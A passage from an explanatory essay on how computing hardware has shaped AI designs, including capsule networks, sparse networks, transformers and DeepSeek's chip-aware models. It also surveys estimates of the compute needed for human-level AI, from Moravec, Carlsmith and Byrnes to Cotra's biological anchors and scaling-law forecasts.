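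In one example, the paper compares two AMD processors. The newer one had slightly more than four times the peak speed of the older one but the same memory bandwidth, which raised the ridge point from about 1 operation per byte to 4.4. A program that did one operation per byte ran no faster on the new chip.

Multiplying two dense matrices, in which nearly all entries are nonzero, takes many operations for each byte moved to or from memory. For two matrices with *n* rows and *n* columns, the computer does about 2*n*³ operations on 3*n*² numbers, counting the result. If each number takes two bytes and crosses the memory channel once, that is *n*/3 operations per byte, or 2,000 for matrices with 6,000 rows.

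Nvidia lists its current Rubin GPU at 4,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, with a memory bandwidth of 19.2 terabytes per second. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a ridge point of 208 operations per byte. A dense network might need 10¹⁸ operations for some job, and a sparse network, with most of its connections removed, only 10¹⁷. The sparse network's remaining connections are scattered through memory, so the chip uses each number it fetches only a few times.

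| Design | Operations | Operations per byte | Speed reached (trillions per second) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 10¹⁸ | 208 or more | 4,000 | 250 seconds |
| Sparse, at break-even | 10¹⁷ | 20.8 | 400 | 250 seconds |
| Sparse | 10¹⁷ | 10 | 192 | 521 seconds |
| Sparse, with very little reuse | 10¹⁷ | 0.25 | 4.8 | 5.8 hours |

At ten operations per byte, the sparse network takes twice as long as the dense one, even though it does a tenth of the work. A researcher who timed both on this chip would keep the dense one. The last row uses the upper end of the range that Williams and colleagues give for multiplying a sparse matrix by a single column of numbers. Their figure is for 64-bit numbers. Shorter numbers would improve it, but by far less than the factor of 80 needed to break even.

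The rule gives upper limits that real programs fall short of. In Epoch AI's worked example, a training run used 30% of its chips' rated speed. A dense network running at 30% would need 833 seconds, and the sparse network at ten operations per byte would finish sooner if programmers could get it close to its own limit. That is hard because programmers have spent years tuning code for dense networks and very little time on code for most other designs.

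The hardware also favours designs that tolerate low-precision numbers. According to the same specification sheet, a Rubin GPU performs 33 trillion operations per second on 64-bit numbers and 35,000 trillion on 4-bit numbers in training. A design that needs 64-bit precision can therefore do about a thousandth as many operations per second as one that can use 4-bit numbers. Neural networks tolerate low precision unusually well, unlike many scientific calculations.

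Even in matrix multiplication, programmers choose faster code over fewer operations. Mathematicians have known since 1969 how to multiply two large matrices with fewer operations than the schoolbook method takes. *MAC Performance and Algorithmic Optimization in Matrix Multiplication Workloads* (2026) notes that many high-performance libraries still favour carefully tuned versions of the schoolbook method, because actual speed depends heavily on how well the code fits the chip.

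### Two designs that fitted badly

Links between processors can make a machine a poor fit for a program as easily as memory can. The Connection Machine CM-2 that ran Moravec's robot program at only 40 MIPS had 4,096 tiny processors joined in a grid. He told Hanson that it was very good at problems in which each point of a grid needs only its neighbours' values, such as calculating the stresses in a solid object. But to combine sensor readings with a map, his program had to realign two separate grids repeatedly, and the processors sat idle while each new alignment moved data across the machine.

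He tried half a dozen arrangements during a 1992 sabbatical at Thinking Machines, the manufacturer. The best yielded about 10,000 instructions per second per processor, and he concluded that two ordinary 20-MIPS workstations would have been cheaper and more convenient. A later model, the CM-5, had a more flexible network that would have suited him better, but the smallest one cost a few million dollars. This is one programmer's recollection of one program, though he adds that other users had the same experience and that the CM-2s in AI laboratories stood mostly idle.

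Capsule networks, which Sara Sabour, Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton introduced in 2017 for recognising images, are a better-documented case. A capsule outputs a list of numbers, rather than the single number that a unit in an ordinary network outputs. The list can describe whether a part of an object is present, along with its position and angle. Each capsule predicts what larger object its part belongs to, and a procedure called routing by agreement passes its output on to the capsules that match the prediction. Another step, called squashing, rescales the numbers in each list. The inventors hoped to correct weaknesses of convolutional networks, such as their trouble with rotated objects.

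In *Machine learning systems are stuck in a rut*, Barham and Isard (2019) describe trying to run a convolutional version of these networks at Google. It ran reasonably well on CPUs but much worse on GPUs and Google's own AI chips. Part of the reason was the software between the researcher and the chip. Researchers write a network in a framework, which translates it into calls to kernels, small routines that specialists have tuned for one operation on one kind of chip. The frameworks had excellent kernels for a few common operations, but not for the capsule calculations.

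Barham and Isard could use tools that search for new kernels automatically, but these were unreliable. For an ordinary convolution, an hour's search produced code eight times slower than the tuned version. For the capsule calculation, one tool took about 17 minutes to find a kernel that beat hand-written GPU code, and a whole network needs many kernels. The easiest and fastest solution was to assemble the calculation from existing operations, but this required copying and rearranging about a hundred times as much data as necessary. By the roofline rule, a hundredfold increase in memory traffic cuts the speed of a memory-limited program to a hundredth.

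Barham and Isard argue that chips favour software built around a few large, inflexible kernels, and that these kernels shape the languages researchers use to express their ideas. A researcher with an unusual idea then has to do a compiler engineer's work before finding out whether the idea is any good, and framework developers have little reason to fix this.

Other groups measured the problem on GPUs and agreed that routing was the slow part, but disagreed about the cause. *Enabling Highly Efficient Capsule Networks Processing Through A PIM-Based Architecture Design* (2019) reports that, during routing, an Nvidia P100 used its arithmetic units at 38.6% of capacity and the units that move data at 85.9%, which suggests that memory was the bottleneck. *CapsAcc* (2018), which proposes a chip for capsule networks, found that the layer containing the routing took about ten times as long as the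 earlier layers, but attributed this to the arithmetic of squashing. In *Accelerating Capsule Networks with Tensor Comprehensions* (2018), two Princeton students, Nair and Jiang, made training 2.2 times as fast by generating new kernels, so some of the slowness was avoidable.

### Why transformers suited parallel chips

The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, replaced recurrent networks, which had been the standard for text. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and keeps a running summary, called its state. In symbols,

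*h*ₜ = *f*(*h*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ),

where *x*ₜ is the token at position *t* and *h*ₜ the state after reading it. The network cannot process the thousandth token until it has finished the 999th. A transformer uses an operation called attention, which compares each token directly with those before it. During training the whole text is already known, so the chip can work on all thousand positions at once.

Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google, who introduced the transformer in 2017, compared attention layers with recurrent layers. For a text of *n* tokens, each represented by *d* numbers, an attention layer needs on the order of *n*²*d* operations and a recurrent layer *nd*². With 4,000 tokens and *d* = 1,000, attention does about four times as much arithmetic. But the recurrent layer needs 4,000 sequential steps, while the number of sequential steps in the attention layer does not grow with the length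 of the text. A chip with thousands of arithmetic units can do many of the attention layer's operations at once, so that layer finishes sooner despite needing more of them.

Recurrent networks also do less computation with each parameter the chip reads from memory. Suppose a chip trains one on 32 texts at once, each a thousand positions long. At each position, it uses each parameter for 32 multiplications and 32 additions, which is 32 operations per byte if a parameter takes two bytes. A Rubin GPU needs 208 operations per byte to reach its peak speed. A transformer processes all thousand positions of the 32 texts together, so it does about 32,000 operations per byte. Programmers can narrow this gap, for example by training on more texts at once or by keeping the parameters in the small, fast memory on the chip itself, but neither method reduces the number of steps that must run in sequence.

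Vaswani and colleagues trained their larger transformer in three and a half days on eight GPUs, and it translated English into German better than any earlier system. *Physical Foundation Models* (Wright, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the success of AlexNet and the transformer in substantial part to how well dense matrix multiplication suits GPUs.

Transformers suit this hardware well in training but much less well in use. A trained transformer generates text one token at a time, like other language models, and for each new token it has to read stored results for all the previous ones. A recurrent network reads only a fixed-size state. The transformer's advantage would have seemed smaller if developers in 2017 had cared mainly about generating long texts efficiently.

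### Models designed around particular chips

Developers now adapt their models to specific chips before training them. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published an unusually detailed account of how it did this for its V3 language model. It trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. An H800 calculates about as fast as an H100 in the number formats AI uses, but its links to neighbouring chips carry 400 gigabytes per second, compared with 900 for the H100's.

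DeepSeek's V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain 256 small networks called experts, and the model sends each token to eight of them, so only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters are active at a time. The experts are spread across many chips, with eight chips in each machine. Links between chips in the same machine are fast, but links between machines are much slower. If a token's eight experts were in eight different machines, its data would have to cross the slow links eight times. DeepSeek therefore limited each token to experts in at most four machines.

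For similar reasons, the company trained largely with 8-bit numbers. It also compressed the stored results for earlier tokens to about 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, because the chip has to reread them for every new token. The limit of four machines is the clearest case of hardware shaping the design, since it rules out some combinations of experts for reasons unrelated to language.

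Huawei also designed models to suit its own Ascend chips. For Pangu Ultra MoE, a model with 718 billion parameters that it described in 2025, Huawei simulated how networks of different shapes would run on Ascend hardware and chose one that suited it. It then trained the model on about 6,000 chips, using 30% of their rated speed. A smaller model, Pangu Pro MoE, divides its experts into equal groups and makes every token use the same number from each group. With one group per chip, every chip gets the same amount of work, so none has to wait for an overloaded one. In August 2025 DeepSeek said that it had chosen a number format in its V3.1 model for Chinese chips that were not yet on sale.

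These are all variations on the transformer. They are good evidence that hardware determines details such as how many experts to use and where to put them, but weaker evidence about whether it determines the choice between different kinds of AI, because no company has published a comparable account of a radically different design that it tried and gave up.

### Building a fixed model into the chip

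A developer can also build a chip around a single trained model, giving up programmability. Wright and colleagues argue that this has become sensible because one large model now serves many purposes and its developers replace it only about once a year. The company Taalas has made a chip, HC1, with the parameters of Llama 3.1 8B (a small language model from Meta) wired in. It reportedly produces about 10,000 tokens per second for one user, roughly ten times as fast as a GPU running the same model, and uses about a tenth of the power. Another group predicts a thousandfold energy saving from a design that encodes parameters in the layout of a chip's metal wiring.

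Wiring the parameters into the hardware removes the need to fetch them, which is the main bottleneck when a network serves a single user. But a transformer still has to store and reread its intermediate results for earlier tokens. Wright and colleagues would therefore like to perform the whole calculation physically, for instance by sending light through a block of glass whose fine structure represents the parameters. They think such devices might one day run models with 10¹⁵ or even 10¹⁸ parameters. Reading 10¹⁸ parameters once from a separate memory at a trillion bits per second would take about 90 days. Their estimates are rough and don't cover how to train a model of that size.

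Fixed chips cannot serve as spare hardware for a new AI design. A data centre full of GPUs can switch to a newly invented design as soon as someone writes the code for it, whereas one full of HC1s can only run Llama 3.1 8B. If a large share of AI hardware took this form, the world's total computing capacity would overstate what a new design could use.

### Whether the losing idea was better

Showing that an idea lost only because of the hardware requires knowing how it would have done on hardware that suited it, which Hooker concedes is hard to find out. Neural networks are a convincing case because they later got such hardware and won. Ideas that never got it have no comparable record, so it is hard to tell the good ones from the bad.

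Researchers disagree about how much hardware has held back capsule networks. *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* (Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues, 2023) argues that the idea itself is at fault. Capsules were supposed to break an object down into a hierarchy of parts, but the paper claims that the original capsule network forms no such hierarchy. It concludes that these networks most likely cannot work beyond toy examples. If so, chips designed for capsules would have run them faster without improving the results. *Learning with Capsules* (2022), a survey, follows Barham and Isard in blaming frameworks and chips for much of the networks' slowness. It says that a version that kept the advantages of capsules and ran well on current hardware would be a significant breakthrough.

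Both explanations may be true, since an idea can be flawed and also slow to run. But the slowness may have made the flaw harder to find, because slow experiments are expensive and people run fewer of them. Six years passed between the first capsule network and the paper by Mitterreiter and colleagues. The hardware lottery therefore does harm even when the losing idea is flawed, because researchers take longer to find out why it fails.

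Sparse networks provide cleaner evidence, because researchers can judge them by their errors and number of operations without timing them. Hooker reports that removing individual connections wherever they matter least is a very successful way to compress a network, but the chips and kernels of 2020 could not use the reduction in arithmetic to run the network faster. The hardware lottery predicts this kind of result, in which a good idea performs poorly because the available hardware does not suit it.

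In the blog Computer Architecture Today, Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg of Google DeepMind set out the case that deep learning won on merit, though they do not fully accept it. By Sutton's argument, neural networks won because they kept improving on bigger machines. If everyone uses the same kind of chip, ideas also compete on more equal terms, and every improvement to the chip helps everyone. But nearly all the extra computation of the past decade has come as matrix multiplication, so a method that could have made excellent use of another kind of computation has not had the chance to show it. Deep learning's record shows that it makes good use of GPUs, but not whether it would have won on other machines with the same budget.

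### Do chips follow algorithms?

Algorithms also influence chip design. Nvidia did not design its early graphics cards for neural networks, but it has since redesigned its products around them, adding the low-precision formats and matrix instructions that Dally lists. Its A100, released in 2020, can skip zeros in a sparse network if two of every four values are zero, which is a restricted form of the sparsity researchers wanted. DeepSeek ended its account of V3 with a list of changes it would like chip makers to adopt.

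Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg describe the result as a feedback loop in which chips favour certain algorithms, those algorithms become dominant, and companies then build more specialised chips for them. A researcher can change an algorithm in a week, but chips change more slowly. Hooker notes that a chip pays for itself only if people will use it for more than three years, so designers aim at operations that already have a secure commercial future. Researchers must therefore show that a new idea works on chips made for earlier ones.

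Hardware can still break out of this loop, as GPUs did when they spread beyond graphics. Nvidia had made them programmable enough for scientific work before anyone trained AlexNet. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg want AI chips to stay similarly general, and consider a chip too specialised if it cannot adapt to new approaches.

### Repairing a bad fit in software

Better code can sometimes make a slow design practical on existing chips. The transformer was already well suited to GPUs, but for its first five years the usual code for its attention step wrote a large table of comparisons between tokens to main memory and then read it back. In 2022 Tri Dao and colleagues at Stanford published FlashAttention, which works through the table in small blocks that fit in the chip's fast memory and recalculates some values later instead of storing them. In one test on an A100, it raised the number of operations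 from 66.6 to 75.2 billion but cut memory traffic from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes. The running time fell from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds, and the result was the same.

Researchers have also made some recurrent networks better suited to parallel hardware. Albert Gu and Tri Dao presented Mamba in 2023. It is a state-space model, a kind of recurrent network in which each new state is a linear function of the last one. Because these steps are linear, a computer can combine the first with the second and the third with the fourth at the same time, then combine the pairs, and so on. A thousand steps then take about ten rounds instead of a thousand. Gu and Dao also kept the state in the chip's fast memory. They reported that Mamba produced text up to five times as fast as a transformer of similar size.

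Recurrent networks had to be simplified in stages to run well on GPUs. The older ones update their state in a non-linear way, which makes their steps harder to combine. In 2024 Dao and Gu published Mamba-2, which restricts the update further so that most of the work becomes matrix multiplication, the operation GPUs do best. Its central layer ran two to eight times as fast as Mamba's.

Whether better software can make an AI design much faster depends on why the design is slow. If the code moves data wastefully, as with attention and probably much of the capsule calculation, a skilled programmer may be able to speed it up by a large factor within months. A newly discovered design with this problem could therefore make good use of the world's existing GPUs fairly soon after its discovery. If each step really needs the result of the one before, rewriting the code won't help, and the design would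 gain little from GPUs however many there were. Its owners would have to wait two or three years for a new chip.

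## Why the hardware requirement has to be guessed in advance

How soon anyone could use a new AI design depends on how much and what kind of hardware it needs. Nobody can measure the amount before the design exists, because a hardware requirement is a property of a particular program, not of the task.

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Steven Byrnes (2023) illustrates this with the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that generally ran at 3 megahertz (3 million clock cycles a second). In the 1990s, 25-megahertz home computers could imitate the console well enough for people to play its games. A programmer who later tried to reproduce the console's behaviour exactly struggled to run his program at full speed on a 3,000-megahertz computer. Someone who knew only the exact program would have concluded that the games need a computer 120 times as fast as the ones that had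 already run them.

Researchers have to choose a size before they can test a design. They decide how many parameters a network will have, how much text to train it on and how many chips to rent, and they see the results only after spending the money. A success proves that the chosen amount of hardware is enough, but not that it is necessary, since a program nobody has written yet might need less.

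Even a measured requirement soon goes out of date. The paper *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the training compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls about threefold a year. If that continued for ten years, a requirement measured today would be about 59,000 times too high.

### Guessing too low and guessing too high

Suppose a design works well at 10¹⁵ operations per second, but a researcher tests it at 10¹². The test fails, as Moravec thought learning programs would have failed at 1 MIPS, and the result looks much the same as if the idea were worthless. The mistake of rejecting the design can last for decades, because people rarely repeat an experiment they believe has failed.

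People who guess too high wait for hardware they don't need. Moravec thought in 1998 that human-level AI needed 100 million MIPS. The largest supercomputers of the time could do a few million MIPS and cost tens of millions of dollars, and he saw no sense in using one to imitate a single person when millions of people were available. He expected human-like machines only when a computer capable of 100 million MIPS cost about $1,000, which he predicted for the 2020s. If the true requirement had been a hundredth of his estimate, the supercomputers of 1998 would have been large enough, but anyone who trusted the estimate would have had no reason to try.

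Dan Clemmensen, a computer engineer who commented on Moravec's paper, thought the hardware might already be cheap. Deep Blue had 256 special circuits for judging chess positions, and he guessed that each would fit on a reprogrammable chip costing $20. By that estimate, an engineer could give a desktop computer Deep Blue's power for less than $6,000, without restricting it to chess. In that case, he wrote, human-level AI was "merely" a small matter of programming. He and Moravec had roughly the same facts about hardware but disagreed about whether researchers should already be writing the software.

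People who guess too high can also overbuild. This wastes money but produces a working system that engineers can then try to shrink. DistilBERT, for example, is a smaller version of BERT. When a whole field waits for more hardware instead, nobody has a system to shrink, and a hardware overhang may build up in the meantime.

### Moravec's estimate from the retina

Because no human-level program existed to measure, Moravec based his estimate on the brain. He chose the retina, the layer of nervous tissue at the back of the eye, because it did a job computers could also do.

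The retina sends signals to the brain along about a million nerve fibres. Each fibre reports an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image, and the retina processes about ten images a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so matching the retina takes

100 instructions × 1,000,000 detections × 10 per second = 10⁹ instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.

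Moravec put the volume of the brain at 100,000 times that of the retina. If the rest of the brain does as much computation per unit of volume, then matching the whole brain takes

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS.

Moravec's estimate works out to 1,000 instructions per second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. He agreed that this was probably too little to simulate a neuron, which can send 1,000 precisely timed pulses in a second. His estimate was for efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons achieve together.

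Moravec checked his estimate for the brain against chess. Deep Blue played about as well as Kasparov with 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess at one-thirtieth efficiency. But he had no independent measurement of that efficiency, and a different fraction would have supported a different estimate just as well. Chess also did not require a computer as fast as Deep Blue. By Byrnes's estimate, later programs play at a superhuman level using neural networks with fewer than 50 million parameters, while a honeybee's brain has perhaps a billion synapses, the connections between neurons.

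Anders Sandberg, another commentator on Moravec's paper, doubted that the retina is typical. It is a flat and highly optimised structure, whereas the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, is a dense three-dimensional network. He made his own estimate by counting signals in the cortex. He assumed that its neurons form about 10⁸ columns of roughly 100 neurons each, and that each column connects to 1% of the others. This gives

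10⁸ × 10⁸ × 0.01 = 10¹⁴ links.

If each link carries 100 signals a second and a computer can handle each signal with one instruction, matching the cortex requires 10¹⁶ instructions per second, or 10 billion MIPS. This is a hundred times Moravec's figure, a difference of less than seven years if computing power doubles every year.

Sandberg also said that Moravec should have compared numbers of neurons instead of volumes. The brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, which is a smaller ratio than Moravec used, so the correction lowers his estimate to between 1 and 10 million MIPS. Sandberg mistakenly concluded that Moravec's estimate might be one or two orders of magnitude too small.

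Moravec defended volume as a measure by arguing that evolution can make one large neuron or two small ones with the same resources. He rejected counting signals because what matters is the final computation, "not the fuss in doing it". He accepted that the retina might be unusual, but could not tell whether evolution had packed it with more computation than other tissue because sight is so important, or with less because the retina has to be transparent.

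### Later estimates from the brain

Joseph Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, made the most thorough attempt at this kind of estimate in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). He consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods.

The mechanistic method, to which he gives the most weight, estimates the computation needed to model the brain's parts closely enough to reproduce the brain's abilities. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each passes on a signal 0.1 to 1 times per second, for a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals per second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP per signal gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

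Moravec's calculation is an example of the functional method, which scales up from a part of the brain that computers can already imitate. Carlsmith trusts this method less, partly because the retina differs from the rest of the brain. The limit method derives an upper bound from the brain's energy use and the minimum energy that physics requires to erase one bit of information. The communication method, which Carlsmith discusses only briefly, is based on how much information the brain can move around.

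Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. He thinks there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed. An Nvidia V100, which cost about $10,000 in 2020, could do about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so hardware within his range of estimates was already on sale. He warns that the experts he spoke to may have leaned towards low estimates, and that his figures assume enough memory and bandwidth to use the processor fully.

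Byrnes goes further, giving a 75% chance that one gaming computer of January 2023, with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, could run an AI as able as the mathematician John von Neumann at human speed. He assumes that developers have had about three years to make the AI efficient after the way to build it becomes widely known. He starts from the mechanistic method, but thinks the evidence favours 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ signals per second and one FLOP per signal. He then argues that a program using the brain's learning methods directly would need far less computation than a simulation of neurons, perhaps a hundredth as much, though he admits that he doesn't justify that number. He therefore considers 10¹⁴ FLOP/s a very cautious upper limit, which is slightly more than the card's 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s.

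| Estimate | How it was made | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1998 | Vision programs, scaled from retina to brain by volume | 10¹⁴ |
| Sandberg, 1998 | Signals between columns of the cortex | 10¹⁶ |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | Signals across synapses, 1–100 FLOP each | 10¹³–10¹⁷ |
| Byrnes, 2023 | The same, with lower values throughout | at most 10¹⁴ |
| Users of the forecasting site Metaculus, early 2023 | Median of 108 forecasts, for human-level AI five years after its first demonstration | 3 × 10¹⁷ |

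The comparison is rough because the first two figures count instructions and the others count FLOP. The agreement between Moravec and Byrnes is also weaker evidence than it seems, because every estimate except perhaps the forecasters' is based on the brain. If software can be much more efficient than the brain, or remains much less efficient for a long time, all of those estimates are wrong.

### How much memory a brain needs

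The estimates differ much more on memory. Moravec assumed that each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses stores about one byte, which makes 100 million megabytes. This gave the brain the same ratio of memory to speed that computers had long had, about one megabyte for each MIPS. AI chips now have far less memory for their speed, and the ratio for the B200, with 192 gigabytes for 10¹⁶ operations per second, is roughly a fifty-thousandth of Moravec's. One B200 exceeds Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on paper, but it would take about 520 of them to hold Moravec's 100 terabytes.

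Byrnes avoids the problem by arguing that the brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes of information. He guesses that a tenth of the cortex holds the kind of knowledge found in a language model, and that this part would compress to about 10¹⁰ bits. The whole cortex would then hold about 10¹¹ bits, or roughly 10 gigabytes. As a check, he notes that someone who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would accumulate about the same amount. The graphics card could read all 10 gigabytes from its memory 100 times a second.

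Byrnes published two corrections in June 2024. He raised his limit to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of people with extraordinary memories, such as Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. He also accepted that he had confused the information a brain has stored with the capacity it needs for learning, which may be much larger because a learner must track many possibilities that turn out to be false. He left his probabilities unchanged because he expects a running AI to consult only a small part of its memory at a time. But 100 gigabytes would not fit in the card's own 24 gigabytes of memory, so the case for a single card now depends on that expectation or on the true figure being well below the limit.

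Some of his readers think that the number of synapses matters regardless of the amount of information. One argued that an efficient circuit often stores the same information in many places, because each place has to use it at the same time. On this view, a model of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses would need about 100 of the graphics cards just to supply enough memory bandwidth. Another reader calculated that 17 H100s could do the brain's arithmetic, but that storing one byte per connection would take 68 terabytes, the memory of about 850 H100s.

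Wright and colleagues think human-level AI might need 10¹⁵, 10¹⁸ or even 10²¹ parameters, because the brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses and real neurons are more complicated than artificial ones. At one byte per parameter, their lowest figure would take up 10,000 times as much memory as Byrnes's revised limit. More neuroscience would help only partly, because even an exact account of the brain's memory would not show how much of it a different design could do without.

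### Running a system and training it

All these figures are for the compute needed to run a system. Training usually takes far more, because it involves running the system over and over. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image-labelling network that needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label one image but took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, a billion times as much. Moravec similarly expected supercomputers at the factory, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the computer in a robot, to do the training and copy the results into every robot.

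The ratio is far smaller in people. Byrnes compares the twenty years it takes to raise a competent engineer with one year of the engineer's work, a ratio of 20. He cites an estimate from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, that the ratio for AI might be several hundred million. Byrnes has no firm explanation for the difference. Some people suggest that a brain of human size would ideally learn for millions of years, but that this could not evolve because people die. He thinks there is some truth in that, but also that the brain learns in a different way from a language model.

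Estimates of when AI could arrive depend heavily on the ratio. If it is about 20, a gaming computer that could run a human-level AI could also train one over decades, and a few dozen such computers might do it in a year if the work can be divided efficiently among them. If it is several hundred million, only the largest developers could train the AI, even though millions of people owned hardware that could run it.

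### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, built a forecast on training compute. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asked when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" model, meaning one whose effect on the world would be at least as great as the Industrial Revolution's. She first estimated how much training compute this would take with the methods of 2020, using the formula

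training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *KP*^α.

*F* is the computation the model uses for each second of human-speed experience. Cotra set it at 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten times her central estimate for the brain, because the designs of 2020 seemed cruder than the brain's. *P* is the number of parameters, about 3 × 10¹⁴ if the model has the same ratio of parameters to computation as existing networks. *KP*^α is the number of training examples, which grows with *P* at a rate she took from experiments on smaller models.

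*H*, the effective horizon length, is how many seconds of experience the model needs before anyone can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. A model that predicts the next word gets this feedback almost at once, but a model learning to manage a long project might get it only after months. Lengthening the horizon from one second to one day multiplies the training compute by 86,400. Cotra called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty and considered everything from one second to several years plausible.

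She combined this approach with others that compare AI training with human development or evolution. Epoch AI summarises her six "anchors" as follows.

| Anchor | What it assumes | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | AI learns about as efficiently as a person from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
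| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, with feedback over years | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback within about 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback within about 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All the computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six anchors are far too low. The medians span thirteen orders of magnitude, so the overall estimate depends heavily on the weights, which express Cotra's own judgement. Some of the comparisons are also loose. The evolution anchor, for example, treats the average ancestor as doing as much computation as a nematode worm, and assumes that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time.

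Cotra then projected how quickly computation would get cheaper, how much more developers would spend and how fast algorithms would improve. Her model gave transformative AI a probability of about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100.

Six years later, Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) reviewed these assumptions, using John Crox's comparison of them with Epoch AI's data. It finds that Cotra was close on spending and on the price of computation. Her worst error was in algorithmic progress, which she expected to multiply the value of each FLOP by about 1.3 a year, when the measured figure was about 3. Because of this and smaller errors in the same direction, she expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

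GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. If transformative AI needs a trillion times as much effective compute, reaching that level would take about 22 years at 3.6-fold annual growth and about 12 years at 10.7-fold. When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into a later version of Cotra's model, the model's forecast moved to 2030.

Cotra based her rate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study of how quickly algorithms had improved at labelling images to AlexNet's standard, and then lowered it. She said she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model. The blogger Nostalgebraist mentioned this weakness in passing soon afterwards.

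Alexander thinks the anchors did surprisingly well. He says the high and low ones nearly cancel out, and that keeping only the most plausible one, a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days, would barely change the forecast. But nobody can yet check the hardware requirement itself, and his evidence is only that the anchors fit his impression of how far AI has come and how far it still has to go. The half of Cotra's model that covers how fast effective compute grows has been better tested.

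Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had rejected the whole method because he didn't trust the anchors and expected somebody to find a new kind of AI to which they wouldn't apply. Alexander replies that this hasn't happened so far, though he mentions that the length of tasks AI could do jumped around 2024, when developers began letting models compute for longer before answering. Cotra's formula had no term for this extra computation. The jump was far smaller than the change Yudkowsky had in mind, but it shows that developers can find new uses for the compute that runs a model, which a forecast based on training compute leaves out.

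### Forecasting from small training runs

Developers of large language models no longer have to rely on the brain to choose a size. They train a series of small models and extrapolate. Their usual measure is the loss, which is low when a model gives a high probability to the token that actually comes next. In many experiments the loss has followed a simple formula, known as a scaling law:

loss = *E* + *A*/*C*^*b*,

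where *C* is the training compute and *E* is a floor that no amount of compute can get below. The developer finds *E*, *A* and *b* by fitting the curve to the small runs.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that models trained with 10¹⁹, 10²⁰ and 10²¹ FLOP reach losses of 2.70, 2.50 and 2.34, and that the fitted floor is 1.70. The part of the loss above the floor shrinks by a fifth with every tenfold increase in compute, from 1.00 to 0.80 to 0.64. After four more tenfold increases, at 10²⁵ FLOP, that part should be 0.26, for a total loss of 1.96. The developer can decide whether that improvement is worth using 10,000 times as much compute.

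OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on the language model GPT-4 describes a real forecast of this kind. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without using any results from it, researchers predicted the model's final loss on a collection of OpenAI's own code that had been kept out of the training data. They did this by fitting a curve to the losses of models trained in the same way with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. The prediction was very accurate, but outsiders cannot repeat the calculation because OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's size or training compute.

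Scaling laws can also lead developers to choose the wrong network size. In 2020, OpenAI researchers published laws that suggested using most of any extra compute to make the network larger. Two years later, DeepMind found that developers should increase the number of parameters and the amount of training text at the same rate. It trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, using the same compute as its earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion. Chinchilla did better on most tests and needed less compute to run. Developers who followed the 2020 laws had made their networks several times too large for the text they used.

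A scaling law also applies only to the kind of design it was measured on. Measurements of transformers can't give the values of *A* and *b* for a design nobody has invented. Byrnes thinks that human-level AI will need important new ideas, and that a start-up or a university group might find a design whose performance improves much faster with compute. Such a design could need far less hardware than the curves for transformers suggest. Cotra's forecast has a related weakness, because she extended laws measured on 2020 models to a model with about 1,700 times as many parameters as GPT-3.

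A predicted loss also doesn't show what a model will be able to do. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that performance on familiar tests often improves predictably, but that larger training runs also bring new abilities in surprising ways. OpenAI correctly forecast GPT-4's success rate on a set of short programming problems, but not its performance on a test of whether a model can judge a bet by the odds instead of by how it turned out. Larger models had been getting worse at this test, but GPT-4 did very well. A developer can therefore know the loss that a training run will reach without knowing whether that loss is low enough for the AI to do original research, for instance.

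### Designing chips for unknown models

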